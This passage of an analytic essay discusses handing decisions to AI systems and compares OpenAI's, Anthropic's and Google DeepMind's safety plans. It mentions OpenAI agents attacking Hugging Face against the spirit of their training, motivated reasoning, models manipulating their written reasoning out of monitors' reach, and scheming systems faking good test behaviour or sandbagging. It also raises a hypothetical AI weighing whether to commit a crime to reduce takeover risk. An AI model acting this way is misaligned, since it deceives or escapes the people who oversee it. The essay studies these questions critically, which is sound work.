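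The best objection came from a reader who pointed out that states and companies can rewrite an AI system's whole mind, so anyone who took control of the AI systems would control every institution that relied on them. Bentham's Bulldog replied that systems controlled by a state or a giant company presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and he favours handing off only to virtuous ones. The reader answered that a company could make its systems virtuous to encourage the handoff, then seize control of them afterwards.

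His conditions don't answer this, because they describe the system at the moment of the handoff, while the danger comes from whoever can change it later. Corrigibility doesn't solve the problem, because whoever gains control of a system that accepts retraining can turn it to bad purposes, while a system that refuses retraining can't be corrected if its philosophy goes wrong. Until someone solves this, there is a strong case for keeping moral decisions with people, even if AI systems become better at moral reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog says his essay is mainly about whether to hand off, not when.

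### What the companies ask for

OpenAI has planned for years to automate safety research. In 2023 it set up a team to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level, and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). The team gave itself four years. OpenAI's current plan is similar. Pachocki writes that the company is building an automated AI researcher and will work with it on alignment, while looking for ways to keep people involved.

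Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level research planning made up a minimal share of the work they delegated. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

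In Greenblatt's terms, this is a partial handoff in which people still set the strategy. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028 that could choose its own research questions, but admits it does not yet know how to get all the way to aligned AI that fully improves itself.

Pachocki asks for more than honesty. He distinguishes goal alignment (trying to do what one has been told) from value alignment (holding general principles and applying them sensibly in unfamiliar or unclear situations). He considers value alignment, which is close to Carlsmith's idea of human-like philosophy, more important in the long term.

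He also gives a real example of it failing. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against tricking people into giving them access, but they lacked the ability or the inclination to extend it, and took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned in training. Pachocki describes another failure, in which a model trained hard on difficult goals learns to bend its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. In people this is called motivated reasoning, and it can mislead someone who isn't trying to deceive anyone.

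OpenAI's main test has been to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can now do more without writing anything down.

Even a perfect record of a model's reasoning would be better for detecting deception than bad judgment. A monitor can spot a plan to hide something in the record. But if the model relies on a weak theory without trying to deceive anyone, its steps will look sensible, and the monitor will flag them only if it can detect that the theory is weak.

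Tests before deployment have missed important failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's later safeguards. The company keeps models in closed environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use. These safeguards are sensible for a system that misbehaves, but they offer much less protection against an honest system that gives bad advice about strategy.

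Anthropic gives a fuller description of the character it wants in the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude to be honest, to express neither more nor less confidence in its beliefs than it has, and to avoid manipulating people. It also wants Claude to treat moral questions with the humility it would bring to open scientific ones, and to adjust its principles and intuitions in light of each other, a method known as reflective equilibrium. But Anthropic wants Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, even when its philosophical reasoning suggests otherwise. For now, the constitution gives human oversight priority over Claude's own ethical judgment.

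Claude's constitution separates what Claude may think from what it may do, which is a reasonable answer to Dai's fear that safety training will suppress moral doubt. But the constitution states aims, and Anthropic still has to find out whether training achieves them. Anthropic's work on the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggests that it takes measurement seriously.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave less attention to honest error. They accept that AI systems may have to take on more safety work if progress speeds up, but they did not design the company's approach mainly for that. They want oversight as good as a person could give if they understood all of a system's reasons, and monitoring that would still work if the system were hostile.

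They also distinguish misalignment, in which a system knowingly does harm its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, in which it doesn't know that it is doing harm. In one of their examples of a mistake, an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They largely set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary testing and engineering precautions to handle them. That is reasonable for a power grid, which engineers can test in parts and repair afterwards, but it applies poorly to an AI system that must judge whether its successor is safe.

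The table compares Pachocki's essay and OpenAI's current practice with Anthropic's constitution.

| Quality | What OpenAI asks for | How OpenAI tests it | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of deception | Honesty, even when the model thinks nobody is watching | Alignment tests and monitoring of written reasoning | Honesty, with no deception or manipulation |
| Calibration | No requirement in Pachocki's essay | No test in the essay | Stated confidence that matches the model's real confidence |
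| Strategic judgment | Little so far, because people decide strategy | No test in the essay | Good judgment in general, with people able to overrule it |
| Philosophical competence | Sensible use of principles in new situations | Monitoring of how behaviour carries over to new situations | Careful moral reasoning, with conventional behaviour as the default |

### Whether the plans neglect judgment

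The plans give less weight to judgment than to deception. Pachocki's essay, Anthropic's constitution and the Google DeepMind paper all discuss how a good system should reason or how people should oversee it, but none sets a level of strategic or philosophical skill that a system must reach before it takes over decisions. If Greenblatt is right that somewhat more of the default risk comes from systems that are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent than from schemers, a plan that tested only for deception could miss over half of that risk.

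For now, the companies can fairly say that people still make the important decisions, but this defence will weaken as the companies delegate more. A system that chooses its own research questions is already making strategic judgments, so if OpenAI keeps to its schedule, it ought to find out before March 2028 how well its systems make them.

Greenblatt gives a reason to deal with scheming first. A scheming system would behave well in tests to win people's trust, so the results of other tests could be highly misleading. Some tests are much more affected than others. A scheming system can pretend to care about careful philosophy, but it can't fake accurate forecasts, because they are scored against what actually happens. It could only lower its score by doing badly on purpose. A high score is therefore good evidence of forecasting skill even if the system is hostile, though it isn't evidence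 that the system will use that skill for the company's benefit.

Developers can therefore start developing tests of judgment before they settle whether their systems are scheming, as Greenblatt would. He expects results about capability to be among the most likely to hold up. He would move effort away from those tests if the systems were clearly scheming. That seems right, because a precise measure of a system's judgment is no use to a company if the system is scheming.

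People could also make up for weak judgment in AI systems by keeping decisions that depend on values for themselves. This works well for large questions that can wait, such as how people should eventually govern space. It is harder when questions about values come up in the middle of other work. Greenblatt imagines an honest AI system lobbying a government while a competing system, which it believes is scheming against humanity, lobbies the same government with superhuman persuasion. He asks how persuasive the honest system should allow itself to be, and whether a system should commit some type of crime if that would substantially reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

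Under a partial handoff, the system could stop and ask people. After a full handoff, it would usually have to decide by itself, with whatever understanding of persuasion and law it already had. Companies that intend to keep people in charge of strategy can therefore test the system's judgment less thoroughly than companies that intend to remove them, but companies should say which they intend.

### An AI system that calls its developer reckless

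Good judgment might lead an AI system to the unwelcome conclusion that its developer is being reckless. Companies can tolerate such criticism to some extent. OpenAI published Pachocki's severe warning on its own website. But as Kahn points out, Pachocki also argues that the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other dangerous AI. A general warning like this leaves the company free to continue.

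A specific warning would be much less welcome. Suppose the company's AI system flags next week's training run as unsafe just before the company tries to raise money. A written warning could later become evidence in a lawsuit. A chief scientist who gave the same warning could resign and speak publicly, but the company can retrain its AI system until it stops giving the warning, and the company may sincerely describe this as correcting excessive caution.

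Anthropic's constitution offers some protection against bias in the company's favor. Under it, Claude should be as candid about Anthropic's conduct as about anything else, and should give the company's interests no special weight when advising people. But Anthropic also trains Claude and decides whether its answers meet that standard. Outside auditors could check by asking Claude to judge anonymized records of safety decisions at several companies, including Anthropic, then repeating the test with the names restored. If Claude judged Anthropic's decisions more leniently the second time, that would be good evidence of bias.

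Pachocki wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards. They could also receive an AI system's advice directly, which would make it harder for the company to hide a warning. But this would also give the company a stronger reason to train away the warnings before outsiders heard them, especially if each one could delay a product. Auditors would then need access to copies of the model from before its final training to check whether it used to give different advice.
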